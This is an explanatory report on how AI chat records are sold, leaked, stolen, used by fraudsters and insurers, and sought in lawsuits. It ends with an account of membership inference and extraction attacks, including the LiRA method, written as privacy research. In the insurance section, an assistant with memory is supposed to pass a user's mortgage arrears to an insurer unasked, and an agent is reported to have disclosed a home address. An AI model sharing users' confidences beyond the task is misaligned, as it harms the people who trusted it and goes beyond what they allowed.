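The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the planned sale of Character.AI users' chats, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. They object that it covers the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Another objection is that the buyer would not have to delete data when users ask, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The court has ordered an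 independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026), the company says that the chats will move with the app so that people can keep using their accounts, and that accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. The judge has not yet approved the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

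The denial is reasonable about the transfer itself, because a new owner needs the chat histories to run the service, and showing people their own conversations is close to the purpose they had in mind. But the attorneys general are worried about what the owner might do afterwards, such as reselling the chats. The exclusion of minors also depends on the ages Character.AI has on record, so the chats of a 15-year-old who passed as an adult could still transfer. Disney's successful $20 million bid for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology excluded user chats, so a buyer that doesn't intend to run the app doesn't need them.

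### Breaches, stolen logins and shared links

Providers have also exposed chats by accident, most often by leaving a database open to anyone who found its address.

| Service | Reported by | What was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Wiz, a security company, January 2025 | More than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys |
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two companion apps | Cybernews, October 2025 | About 43 million messages from 400,000 users, with IP addresses and device identifiers |
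| Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions to other companies' models | 404 Media, early 2026 | About 300 million messages from 25 million users |

These exposures are well established because the people who reported them had seen the data. Researchers found them before any criminal is known to have, and it is unclear whether anyone else copied the records. Two of the three cases involve small apps. Using such an app instead of ChatGPT adds another company that can expose the conversation, even if the app runs on the same model.

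Thieves can also log in as the user. IBM counted more than 300,000 ChatGPT logins in 2025 among the data collected by infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers. Some of those passwords will have stopped working, but each of the others gives a thief access to a whole account.

Some users published their chats without realising how far they would spread. In 2025 ChatGPT users could create a link to a conversation and tick a box that let search engines find it. OpenAI withdrew the option that summer after journalists found thousands of these chats on Google. *Users Share Personal, Emotional, Confidential Info with ChatGPT* (Breaker Rolfe, 2025) reports that the review site SafetyDetectives found personal details and emotional disclosures in a sample of them.

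In August 2025, for a larger study called *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected shared ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini conversations that search engines had indexed and web archives had preserved. They used pattern-matching software to find details such as email addresses and phone numbers, then a language model to find less obvious disclosures. Of 100,342 conversations, 8,131 (8%) contained private information that put someone at risk. Identifiers such as names accounted for 49% of the cases and locations for 40%, while financial, health and login details made up 3% to 4% each.

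The software agreed with expert reviewers 77.5% of the time, so the 8% is approximate. The figure probably understates how much people confide in ordinary chats, since users had chosen to share these. Mollaeefar and colleagues also left out religion, politics and sexual orientation because these are hard to detect reliably. In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation, so someone who checks only the opening before sharing a link could easily miss them. Removing a conversation from search results doesn't delete copies in web archives.

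### What a fraudster gains

Suppose the fraudster who poses as Joan's lender rings many other homeowners too, and asks each of them for $1,000 to stop a foreclosure. The story works only on people who are behind on their mortgage. The average profit per call is:

profit = q × s × L − c

Here q is the share of people called who are in arrears, s is the share of people in arrears who pay the fraudster, L is the amount each of them loses, and c is the cost of a call. For illustration, let s be 5% and c be $2. If the fraudster calls homeowners at random and 2% are in arrears, each call loses $1 on average. If the fraudster calls from a list made up entirely of people like Joan, each call earns $48 on average. The list makes the scheme profitable even though the fraudster is no more persuasive.

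Chat records could also make the fraudster more persuasive. Joan's message contains her lender's name and the number of payments she has missed, details she would expect only the lender to know.

In a trial of personalised deception published in late 2024, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link, to 101 volunteers in four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails that an AI system wrote after researching each person online got 54% to click, the same as emails written by human experts. When a person helped the AI system, 56% clicked.

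The difference is large, but each group had only about 25 people, and clicking a link doesn't mean someone would go on to pay. The personalised emails also differed from the ordinary ones in how well they were written, so personal details may not explain the whole gap. The AI system used only public information, so the trial shows that a fraudster can personalise messages without chat records, but it doesn't measure how much confidential details from chats would add. Those details would probably add most where public sources have nothing, as with Joan's arrears.

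Older people lose a lot of money to fraud, but there is less evidence about them. In a 2025 test by Heiding and the news agency Reuters, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on phishing emails written by chatbots. The test did not compare personalised emails with generic ones.

The price of Character.AI's app suggests roughly how cheap chat records can be. The $24.7 million in cash comes to about $1.18 per US account, and that also covers the brand, the software and the models. A fraudster who paid the same amount for each person's stolen records and took $1,000 from each victim would break even by defrauding about one person in 850.

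### Marketing lists that reached fraudsters

There is good evidence that ordinary commercial data has reached fraudsters. The US Justice Department brought criminal cases against three marketing-data firms, Macromark, KBM Group and Epsilon, for supplying consumer lists to people who ran mail frauds. The fraudsters sent letters promising prizes or psychic help for a fee, and many of their victims were elderly.

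Epsilon held records of what millions of people had bought or responded to, and used statistical models to predict who would answer a particular kind of letter. From 2008 to 2017, employees in one unit sold lists of likely responders to clients who were running frauds, and kept doing so after learning that some clients had been arrested or charged. The lists covered more than 30 million people. In 2021 Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims. In similar cases, Macromark pleaded guilty in 2020 and KBM agreed to pay $42 million in 2021.

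The fraudsters were paying customers and did not need to hack anything. The models that predicted who would answer an honest advertisement worked just as well for a dishonest one. A company that sells lists based on chats would be open to the same abuse unless it checked what its customers were sending. A chat record could also be more useful to a fraudster than a purchase history, because people tell assistants about their loneliness, grief or debts before they have bought anything.

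The comparison is imperfect because Epsilon sold lists of named people with postal addresses, whereas Profound says it sells aggregated data with personal details removed. BiScience is a closer parallel, since earlier research cited by Koi found that it tied browsing data to lasting device identifiers. There is no evidence that BiScience sold chats to fraudsters.

### Whether anyone has traced a fraud to chat records

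No completed fraud has been publicly traced to a sold or leaked chat record. OX Security, which analysed malicious extensions, warned that stolen chats could be used for identity theft and targeted phishing, according to The Hacker News.

In 2024 a hacker took data from Muah.AI, an AI companion site, including email addresses and the sexual prompts users had written. Press reports described blackmailers contacting IT workers among the users and demanding access to their employers' systems. These reports are second-hand, and no court has tested them.

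A similar case involved therapy notes. In 2020 a blackmailer with records stolen from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, emailed thousands of patients and threatened to publish what they had told their therapists unless they paid. A Finnish court convicted a man of the crimes in 2024. The case shows that criminals will exploit confidences on a large scale when they have the text and a way to reach the person who confided.

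How much the lack of a traced fraud shows depends on how likely investigators are to trace one. If n fraud campaigns have used chat records, and investigators have an independent chance d of tracing each one to its source, then:

P(no case traced) = (1 − d)^n

Suppose each campaign has a 1% chance of being traced. The chance that none has been traced is then 61% if there have been 50 campaigns, and below 1% if there have been 500. The absence of traced cases is therefore some evidence against very widespread use of chat records by fraudsters, but almost none against occasional use.

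Fraud that relies on chat records would probably be hard to trace back to them. If a caller knows about Joan's arrears, she will most likely suspect her bank or assume the caller guessed. Investigators of mail fraud had letters and invoices for lists to work from, yet Epsilon's settlement came more than 12 years after it began selling them. Urban VPN started copying chats only in July 2025, so any resulting fraud may not come to light for years.

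Researchers could look for such frauds by inventing people with new phone numbers and email addresses, describing their debts or illnesses to an assistant in a browser with a suspect extension, and waiting to see who makes contact. If someone then called an invented homeowner about a mortgage mentioned nowhere else, the information would almost certainly have come from the chat. The Madrid researchers used a similar method when they planted links in Grok conversations and recorded who opened them.

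## Insurers, pricing data and court access to chat records

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an insurer used a person's chat record to refuse cover or set a price. King's scenario of a health label reaching an insurer remains hypothetical. But such a practice could stay hidden for years. The closest precedent, the sale of driving data from General Motors cars, went on for about seven years before The New York Times exposed it.

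### How driving data reached insurers

General Motors (GM) sells a service called OnStar, which connects a car to emergency help and navigation. It also offered customers a feature called Smart Driver, supposedly to help them assess their own driving. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, alleged that the data had ended up with car insurers. The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* describes its complaint in detail, and Smalley (2026), in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*, adds the allegations from a later lawsuit by state attorneys general. According to the two complaints, the data took this route:

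1. Customers signed up, mostly at the dealership while buying a car. Dealership staff received bonuses for enrolling them, and some customers did not realise they had joined.
2. The car recorded hard braking, fast acceleration, late-night driving and speeds above 80 miles an hour. For some drivers it recorded the location every three seconds.
3. GM sold driving records to the data broker Verisk from December 2016, and to a second broker, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, from nearly three years later. The records included names, addresses and vehicle identification numbers.
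4. The brokers used the vehicle number to match trips to people, and compiled reports that typically covered six months of driving.
5. Insurers bought the reports and used them to refuse cover or set rates. Many drivers found out only when their insurer cancelled a policy or raised a premium.

The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office says GM reportedly earned about $20 million nationwide from selling drivers' data. That is roughly $2 for each of the nearly 10.3 million drivers the states counted, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. On 29 October 2026 GM agreed to pay 36 states $220 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins $7.1M from General Motors* (2026). A separate settlement in California sets penalties of $12.75 million. Together these payments are more than 11 times GM's reported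 earnings from the sales, which should discourage an AI provider from selling chats in the same way.

The FTC's own case ended in January 2026 with an order that bans GM from giving driving and location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get customers' express consent before it collects or shares such data. Trade associations for insurers and data companies had asked the agency to drop the five-year ban, arguing that it would harm consumers. The FTC (2026) refused, noting that drivers could still get a discount by sending their data directly to an insurer through a phone app or a device in the car.

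The FTC therefore acted against the way GM obtained and sold the data, but left insurers free to use driving data that customers knowingly hand over. California law goes further and prohibits insurers from using driving data to set rates, so the sales did not raise premiums there, according to LAist. That rule broke the last of the five links between a confidence and a harm, even though GM had already sold the data. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) reports that the state's insurance regulator said insurers there may use third-party data.

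### Comparing chat records with driving data

The table compares each step with what is known about chat records.

| Step | GM driving data | Chat records |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The car logged trips in the background | The user types the record and the provider stores it |
| Agreement | A sign-up process that the FTC called misleading | Terms spread over several documents, six in OpenAI's case |
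| Sale | GM sold to two brokers under contract | No known sale by a provider to a reporting agency |
| Matching to a person | Vehicle number, name and address | Email address, phone number, and often names in the text |
| Turning data into a price | Counts of braking and speeding | Free text that someone has to interpret |
| Use by an insurer | Refusals and higher rates | No documented case |

The greatest practical difference between driving data and chat records is that chat records are harder to interpret. An insurer can count how often each driver brakes hard and check whether those drivers make more claims. A question about insulin is harder to use, because the user might be asking on behalf of her mother. A language model could sort millions of such messages cheaply, but a car or home insurer would still need evidence that the resulting labels predict claims. A life insurer would not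 need such statistics to act on a message in which a user writes that she has diabetes.

Although no sale of chats to insurers is known, chats could still reach them through data brokers. According to the states, GM promised drivers that it would not give insurers their data without consent, then sold the data to brokers under contracts indicating that the brokers planned to supply insurers. Similarly, an AI provider's promise not to sell chats to one kind of buyer, such as advertisers, would not rule out a sale to a broker. Third parties can also copy chats without the provider's involvement, as Urban VPN's browser extension did. If a broker packaged such chats for insurers, its reports would probably fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on consumer reports.

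GM's customers also found that leaving a programme does not get back data already shared. GM had mistakenly told more than 370,000 people that it was not monitoring them. Smalley reports the states' allegation that GM later removed them from Smart Driver without telling them and left their data with the brokers and insurers. Similarly, if Joan deletes a conversation with her provider, that does not delete a copy another company already holds.

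### Why an insurer would want to know

Insurers worry about adverse selection, the tendency of people who expect to make a claim to buy more insurance than people who don't. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 people a one-year policy that pays $100,000 on death. Suppose also that 900 of them are healthy and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying that year, while the other 100 have diabetes and a 3 in 1,000 chance. The expected payout is $100 for each healthy customer and $300 for each customer with diabetes.

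If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone the same. Leaving out running costs, its break-even price is:

price = (100 × H + 300 × D) / (H + D)

H is the number of healthy customers who pay the common price, and D is the number of customers with diabetes who pay it.

| Situation | H | D | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer knows nothing about health | 900 | 100 | $120 |
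| 300 healthy customers leave | 600 | 100 | $129 |
| 500 healthy customers leave | 400 | 100 | $140 |
| Insurer asks on a form, and 80 people disclose their diabetes and pay $300 | 900 | 20 | $104 |

At a price of $120, healthy customers pay $20 more than it costs to insure them, so some drop their cover. The price then has to rise, and more of them leave. A rival that can identify diabetes makes this worse by offering healthy people a policy for $100. An insurer that would prefer not to investigate its customers may have to do so to keep the healthy ones.

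The last row shows that asking customers about diabetes solves most of the problem. Chat records would help only with the 20 people who concealed their diabetes, each of whom costs the insurer about $196 more than they pay. At $1.18 per account, the price implied by the sale of Character.AI's app, screening all 920 customers would cost about $1,090. It could recover about $3,900, so even an insurer that already asks has an incentive to use chat records.

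In practice the gain would be smaller. The search would wrongly flag people who had asked about a relative's illness, and life insurers can already ask applicants for permission to check their medical records, which are more reliable. US health insurers have less use for a diagnosis because the Affordable Care Act stops them from charging people more for being ill. Chats would be most useful to life and disability insurers when they contain something no doctor has recorded, such as heavy drinking or a symptom the person has not yet had checked.

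### Limits in Colorado and New York

A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, religion, disability and several other traits. The law's examples of outside data include credit scores, social media habits, locations and purchasing habits. Chat records are not among them, but they would very likely count, because the definition covers any source that an insurer uses to supplement traditional underwriting.

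Colorado's law does not ban such data outright. Discrimination is unfair under the law only if using the data harms a protected group disproportionately, and by more than the data's link to insurance losses can justify. A life insurer that learned of Joan's diabetes from a chat could argue that the illness predicts earlier death. The rules implementing the law, which first covered life insurers in 2023, require insurers to supervise and document their use of outside data, so secretly relying on chats would be riskier.

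In a July 2024 letter to insurers, New York's Department of Financial Services explained how it interprets existing insurance law. It expects an insurer that uses outside data to show a sound actuarial connection between the data and the risk, and to check that the data do not stand in for a protected trait. An insurer that refuses an applicant or charges more must explain why and identify the source of the information. This last duty may matter most for Joan. If an insurer told her that a broker had supplied extracts from her conversations, she could complain, and the practice would soon become public.

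Bolivar's *US court rules AI chat logs not protected by attorney-client privilege* describes a pilot in 12 states, including Colorado and California, under which regulators could ask insurers about their AI systems and third-party data. The organisers expected it to run through September 2026. These examinations could uncover chat-derived data that no customer had noticed.

### Insurers that quote inside ChatGPT

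In 2026 insurers gained a direct connection to AI assistants. *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that OpenAI approved the first app from an insurance provider, the Spanish company Tuio, in February, when 12 more were already awaiting approval. *Plymouth Rock Launches ChatGPT for Home Insurance Quotes* (Simpson, 2026) and *Ageas claims UK motor insurer first on ChatGPT* (Simms, 2026) describe later launches.

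| Company | Cover | What the user can do in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Tuio (Spain) | Home | Get a quote |
| Liberty Mutual (US) | Car | Get a quote, in seven states at launch |
| Simply Business (US and UK) | Small business | See indicative prices, then move to the company's own platform |
| APRIL Moto (France) | Vehicle | Get a quote and complete the purchase |
| Plymouth Rock (US) | Home | Get a quote in any state where the company operates |
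| esure, an Ageas brand (UK) | Car | Answer questions and get a quote, then buy on esure's site |

An app of this kind gives the assistant a set of questions that the insurer needs answered. The assistant collects the answers in conversation and sends them to the insurer's server, which returns a price. Rosanes gives the fullest account of one such app, APRIL Moto's. It gathers details of the vehicle, the user's circumstances and the cover they want, and queries the broker's pricing engines in real time. The insurer needs the answers to set a price, but not the conversation around them. None of the coverage of these launches reports an insurer receiving the rest of a user's chats.

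In guidelines published in late 2025, OpenAI told app developers to request only the minimum data a task needs. It also barred them from collecting protected health information and from reconstructing a user's full chat log. Under those rules, Plymouth Rock's app could receive Joan's address and the age of her roof but could not request her January conversation.

The rules restrict what an insurer may ask for, but the assistant determines what goes in the answer. Suppose Joan asks for a home insurance quote, and the app has a box for anything else the insurer should know. With memory switched on, the assistant could add that she has missed two mortgage payments. It would do this to give a complete answer, much as Meta's agent Muse gave a buyer Matt Robb's home address. Joan would see a price in the chat and might never learn what the assistant had sent.

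If an AI assistant gives an insurer the age of Joan's roof, that is a primary use, because she asked for the quote. Passing on her arrears is a secondary use, because she mentioned them to get a letter to her lender. An insurer's web form does not create this problem, since Joan fills in each box herself.

When an AI agent acts without showing each step, people are less likely to notice that it is reusing what they told it. *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Kin, a US home insurer, now lets ChatGPT request quotes for homeowners. Kin uses WebMCP, which lets a website offer its functions directly to AI agents. If the agent answers the insurer's questions from memory, the homeowner may not see the questions. An outdated memory could then put a false answer in the application, and the insurer may contest a later claim because of it.

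Insurers that sell through ChatGPT can avoid paying some agents' commissions, so their interest in the channel is not evidence that they want to read users' chats. Simpson cites a BofA Global Research estimate that AI puts at least $15 billion of independent agents' commissions and fees at risk.

### Chats as evidence in disputed claims

An insurer has a much clearer way to get a chat record after someone makes a claim. Suppose another driver hits Joan's car in June 2027, she sues for a back injury, and the driver's insurer pays for the defence. If Joan mentioned an aching back in her January question about sleeping after a night shift, the insurer's lawyers would want to see that question, because it would suggest the pain began before the crash.

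*From Novelty to Evidence*, a guide for defence lawyers from the law firm Tyson & Mendes, recommends asking claimants which assistants they used, then requesting chats on particular topics from a defined period. Its sample request also asks the claimant to paste a prompt into their own assistant. The prompt tells the assistant to search the chat history for mentions of the accident, diagnoses, treatment and the value of the case, as well as questions about whether to hire a lawyer, and to list each conversation with quotations and dates.

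Evidence gathered this way depends on the assistant's accuracy. The sample prompt includes an instruction not to invent timestamps or content, but an assistant could still miss a conversation or summarise it badly. Exporting the original chats would be more reliable. The firm also warns against demanding someone's whole history, because Californian judges weigh the seriousness of a privacy intrusion against the need for the evidence.

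Using chats in a lawsuit is easier to defend than using them in underwriting, because Joan has made her back the subject of the case and can object to a request before a judge. But she wrote the message with no thought of a lawsuit, and may have speculated about causes in a way she would not have with a doctor taking notes.

### Asking the user and asking the provider

Joan's opponents could ask either her or her provider for the chats, and US law treats the two requests differently. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops companies that store or transmit communications from disclosing their contents. It has exceptions for law enforcement but none for private lawsuits. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that the act probably covers AI providers, because courts have used it to stop parties in civil cases from getting private messages from Facebook and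 MySpace. No reported decision has squarely settled whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a protected communication.

The act does not protect Joan from a request sent to her. Parties to a US lawsuit must hand over relevant documents they control, and a person who can log in and export their chats controls them. A federal court in Michigan reasoned this way in 2008, when it ordered the city of Detroit to authorise the release of text messages held by its pager company. Colorado Lawyer therefore advises lawyers to ask the opposing party for the records, and Tyson & Mendes call a subpoena to the provider "usually a dead end".

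Once Joan expects a lawsuit, she generally has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, so deleting the chat could count against her. If she had deleted it months earlier, in the ordinary course of things, it would usually be gone from her account before anyone asked for it.

### The New York Times case against OpenAI

The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output data that it would otherwise delete, so deletion did not work normally for ChatGPT users that summer. OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he refused in June because he thought it fair to infer that some users delete chats to hide infringement.

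OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in late September, and Creative Collaboration's *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs* (2025) reported the next month that the court had lifted the order. Someone who deleted a conversation about a diagnosis in May could have expected it to disappear within 30 days, but OpenAI had to keep it because of other parties' dispute over newspaper articles.

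The publishers also wanted to read chats, and Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified consumer logs from December 2022 to November 2024 (Anderson Kill, *Special Edition*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) filed formal objections in December. Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026).

OpenAI argued that its users had a privacy interest like that of people whose phone calls are wiretapped. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable?*, Stein disagreed because ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business. He also relied on the safeguards, which included removing identifiers and allowing only the lawyers to see the logs.

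OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the chance that the sample includes any particular one is small. For illustration, suppose OpenAI drew the 20 million at random from 20 billion. Each conversation then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with 500 conversations in the pool has a 39% chance that the sample includes at least one of them:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

The risk to that person is still low, because the lawyers are looking for newspaper text and are not allowed to share the logs with anyone else. But a letter like Joan's could identify its writer. Stein's reasoning may also have longer-lasting effects than the transfer, because other judges can apply it to people whom everyone in the courtroom can identify.

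### When a user's own chats become evidence

In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge in New York did so six weeks later. A grand jury had charged Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Knowing he was under investigation, Heppner used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, and later shared them with his lawyers. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, so prosecutors did not need to get them from Anthropic.

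Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of evidence. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim because Claude is not a lawyer. He added that Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any, and that his lawyers had not told him to use it. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

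Rakoff also found that the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts and answers, train on them and disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. He quoted Stein's remark that users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations.

Broad terms can therefore weaken users' legal position even if the provider never uses the permissions it reserves. Rakoff relied on what the policy put Heppner on notice of, whereas the 1973 HEW committee would have asked what Heppner reasonably understood. The policy was not decisive in this case, because the privilege would have failed anyway without a lawyer in the conversation.

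Heppner also invoked the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that the doctrine protects lawyers' thinking, and that neither Heppner's lawyers nor anyone acting for them had prepared the documents. Judges have been more protective of prompts that lawyers write. In a copyright suit by music publishers, Anthropic asked for every prompt the publishers had used to investigate Claude before suing. The publishers had already handed over the 5,000 prompts and answers their complaint relied on, and the judge let them withhold the rest, according to Boies Schiller Flexner.

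People who represent themselves may receive similar protection. In *Assini v. Hayward* (Fischer, 2026), the plaintiffs in a business dispute subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used to prepare his court filings. They also wanted any chats that mentioned them or the case. On 4 June 2026 Justice Rhonda Fischer of the New York state court quashed the subpoena, treating his chats as preparation for litigation.

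Fischer followed *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal decision from Colorado in March. The judge there found that users can reasonably expect some privacy from an AI tool, even when they know that a company stores the data. Both judges distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal. A more convincing difference is that Heppner had lawyers to prepare his defence, while Recchio was doing a lawyer's work himself.

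The protection may not last, because the plaintiffs intend to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). It is also narrow. Fischer did not decide whether the Stored Communications Act barred the subpoena, and New York's rule covers only material prepared solely in anticipation of litigation. If Joan sues over her back, she may be able to withhold a chat in which she plans her case, but the same argument would not cover her question about sleeping after a night shift, which she asked five months before the crash.

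## Attacks that test what a model was trained on

An insurer can use a lawsuit to get one person's chats at a time, and a judge can refuse the request. The model itself may be another source of chats. Most large providers train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and anyone can question the finished model. If the model has memorized part of a conversation, a stranger might be able to extract it.

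Researchers study this risk with two kinds of attack. Membership inference tests whether a model's training data included a particular text or a particular person's texts. Extraction gets a model to output text it memorised. Both work only because a model fits its training text better than other text.

### Why a model fits its training text better

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually come next in the training text become more probable. Researchers measure the fit by the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better:

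loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text x. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives every token a 50% chance, and 2.30 if it gives every token a 10% chance.

Most of the fit comes from general knowledge. After training on thousands of letters to lenders, a model gives "Dear Sir or Madam" a high probability whether or not Joan's letter was one of them. But nothing earlier in the letter predicts the digits of her loan number, so a model can do better than one chance in ten on each digit only by storing something from the letter itself, which is called memorisation.

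*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models memorised more when a text appeared repeatedly in the training data, when the prompt contained a longer stretch of the original, and when the model was larger. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites theory and experiments suggesting that a model needs some memorisation to do as well as possible on new examples, so developers may not be able to eliminate it without making models worse.

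### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game. A referee trains a model on examples drawn at random from a large collection, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of those examples or a fresh one from the same collection. The attacker can query the model and must say whether the example was used in training. Random guessing is right half the time, so an attacker who reliably does better has learned something about the training data.

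The simplest attack uses a cutoff τ:

answer "member" if loss(x) < τ

Guessing that a text was in the training data because the model predicts it well works poorly, since some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them. Carlini and colleagues tried this rule on an image classifier, where it was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the rule flags most confidently, only 48% were in the training data. The rule was much better at recognising images the model had not been trained on, since an image with a very high loss was almost certainly one of them.

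Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, judges each example against its own standard. The attacker trains many models of the same type as the target, half of them with the text in their data and half without it. Each model gives the text a loss, which produces one cluster of losses for each half. The attacker then measures the target model's loss on the text and compares how well it fits the two clusters:

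Λ(x) = p(target's loss on x | models trained with x) / p(target's loss on x | models trained without x)

A ratio above one favours membership. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if the attacker knew both distributions exactly, no other test based on the loss would catch more members at the same rate of false alarms. LiRA approximates each distribution with a bell curve, after a transformation that improves the fit, so the attacker needs to estimate only two averages and two spreads.

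Suppose that models trained without Joan's letter have an average loss of 3.00 on it, that models trained with it average 2.80, and that the standard deviation is 0.10 in both cases. Her provider's model has a loss of 2.82. That is 0.2 standard deviations from one average and 1.8 from the other, so:

Λ = e^((1.8² − 0.2²)/2) = e^1.6 ≈ 5

The observed loss is about five times as likely if Joan's letter was in the training data. A bland thank-you note might have a loss of 1.50 whether or not the model was trained on it. Its likelihood ratio would be about one, which is no evidence either way, yet the simple cutoff would flag it before Joan's letter.

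LiRA's drawback is the compute it takes, since the full version needs new models for each batch of texts. A lighter version uses only models trained without the text and checks whether the target model's loss on the text is unusually low compared with theirs. Even this takes a great deal of compute for a large language model, so many attacks use a single existing model as a reference and subtract one model's loss from the other's.

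### Why the false-positive rate matters most

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

An attack's average accuracy can mislead. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Their overall accuracy is the same, but only the first is a serious threat to anyone. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members an attack catches) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags).

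Suppose an attacker holds 10,000 candidate texts, of which 100 were in the training data. The attack catches 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 5 of the 100 members and about 10 of the 9,900 non-members, so a flagged text is a real member only about a third of the time. In general, if π is the share of members among the candidates:

P(member | flagged) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

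The table applies this formula to 10,000 candidates, with the attack always catching 5% of members.

| Members among the candidates | False-positive rate | Correct hits | False hits | Chance that a hit is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 1% | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 10 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 250 | 5 | 98% |

Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the last row. Someone searching for one user's letter among everything people might have written is much closer to the third row, or worse off.

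### From hospital records to language models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the idea of training imitations of a target model, called shadow models, to learn how the target behaves on its own training data. They attacked classifiers trained on 10,000 shopping records with Google's and Amazon's commercial machine-learning services. Median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was over 70% on a Texas dataset of hospital discharges.

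Those models had fitted small datasets very closely. The same method did far worse when Carlini and colleagues repeated it on better-trained image classifiers and measured true positives at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It caught 0.3% of training examples on one dataset and 1.6% on another, while LiRA caught 8.4% and 27.6%. Against a small language model that had gone through its training sentences 20 times, LiRA caught 1.4%.

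Large language models are usually harder to attack because developers train them on vast amounts of text and go through it about once. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The AUC was below 0.6 for most kinds of text, and only computer code gave higher scores. Different texts also share many phrases, which blurs the difference between a member and a non-member. About a third of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia articles held back from training appeared somewhere in the training data.

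This result cast doubt on earlier reports of success. Some researchers had used old articles as members and newer ones as non-members, so an attack could score well just by recognising the age of a text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which simple classifiers beat the best attacks on several such benchmarks without using the model.

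The attacks may have done poorly because they used too little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 reference models so that they could use LiRA properly. With typical training, the AUC never reached 0.7. Larger models weren't always easier to attack, and many of the attack's verdicts could change if the training data came in a different order. Repeating the data made the attack work better. The AUC was 0.62 when a model trained once on its full dataset and 0.74 when the same model trained twice on half of it.

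### The 2026 experiments

Banaei and colleagues ran the cleanest test so far. They used OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and recipe are public, and repeated a late stage of its training covering 50 billion tokens. Before training, they paired 7,814 documents with others of similar source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to include in the training data. The official model, trained on the same data except for the replaced passages, gave them a near-perfect reference that no real attacker would have.

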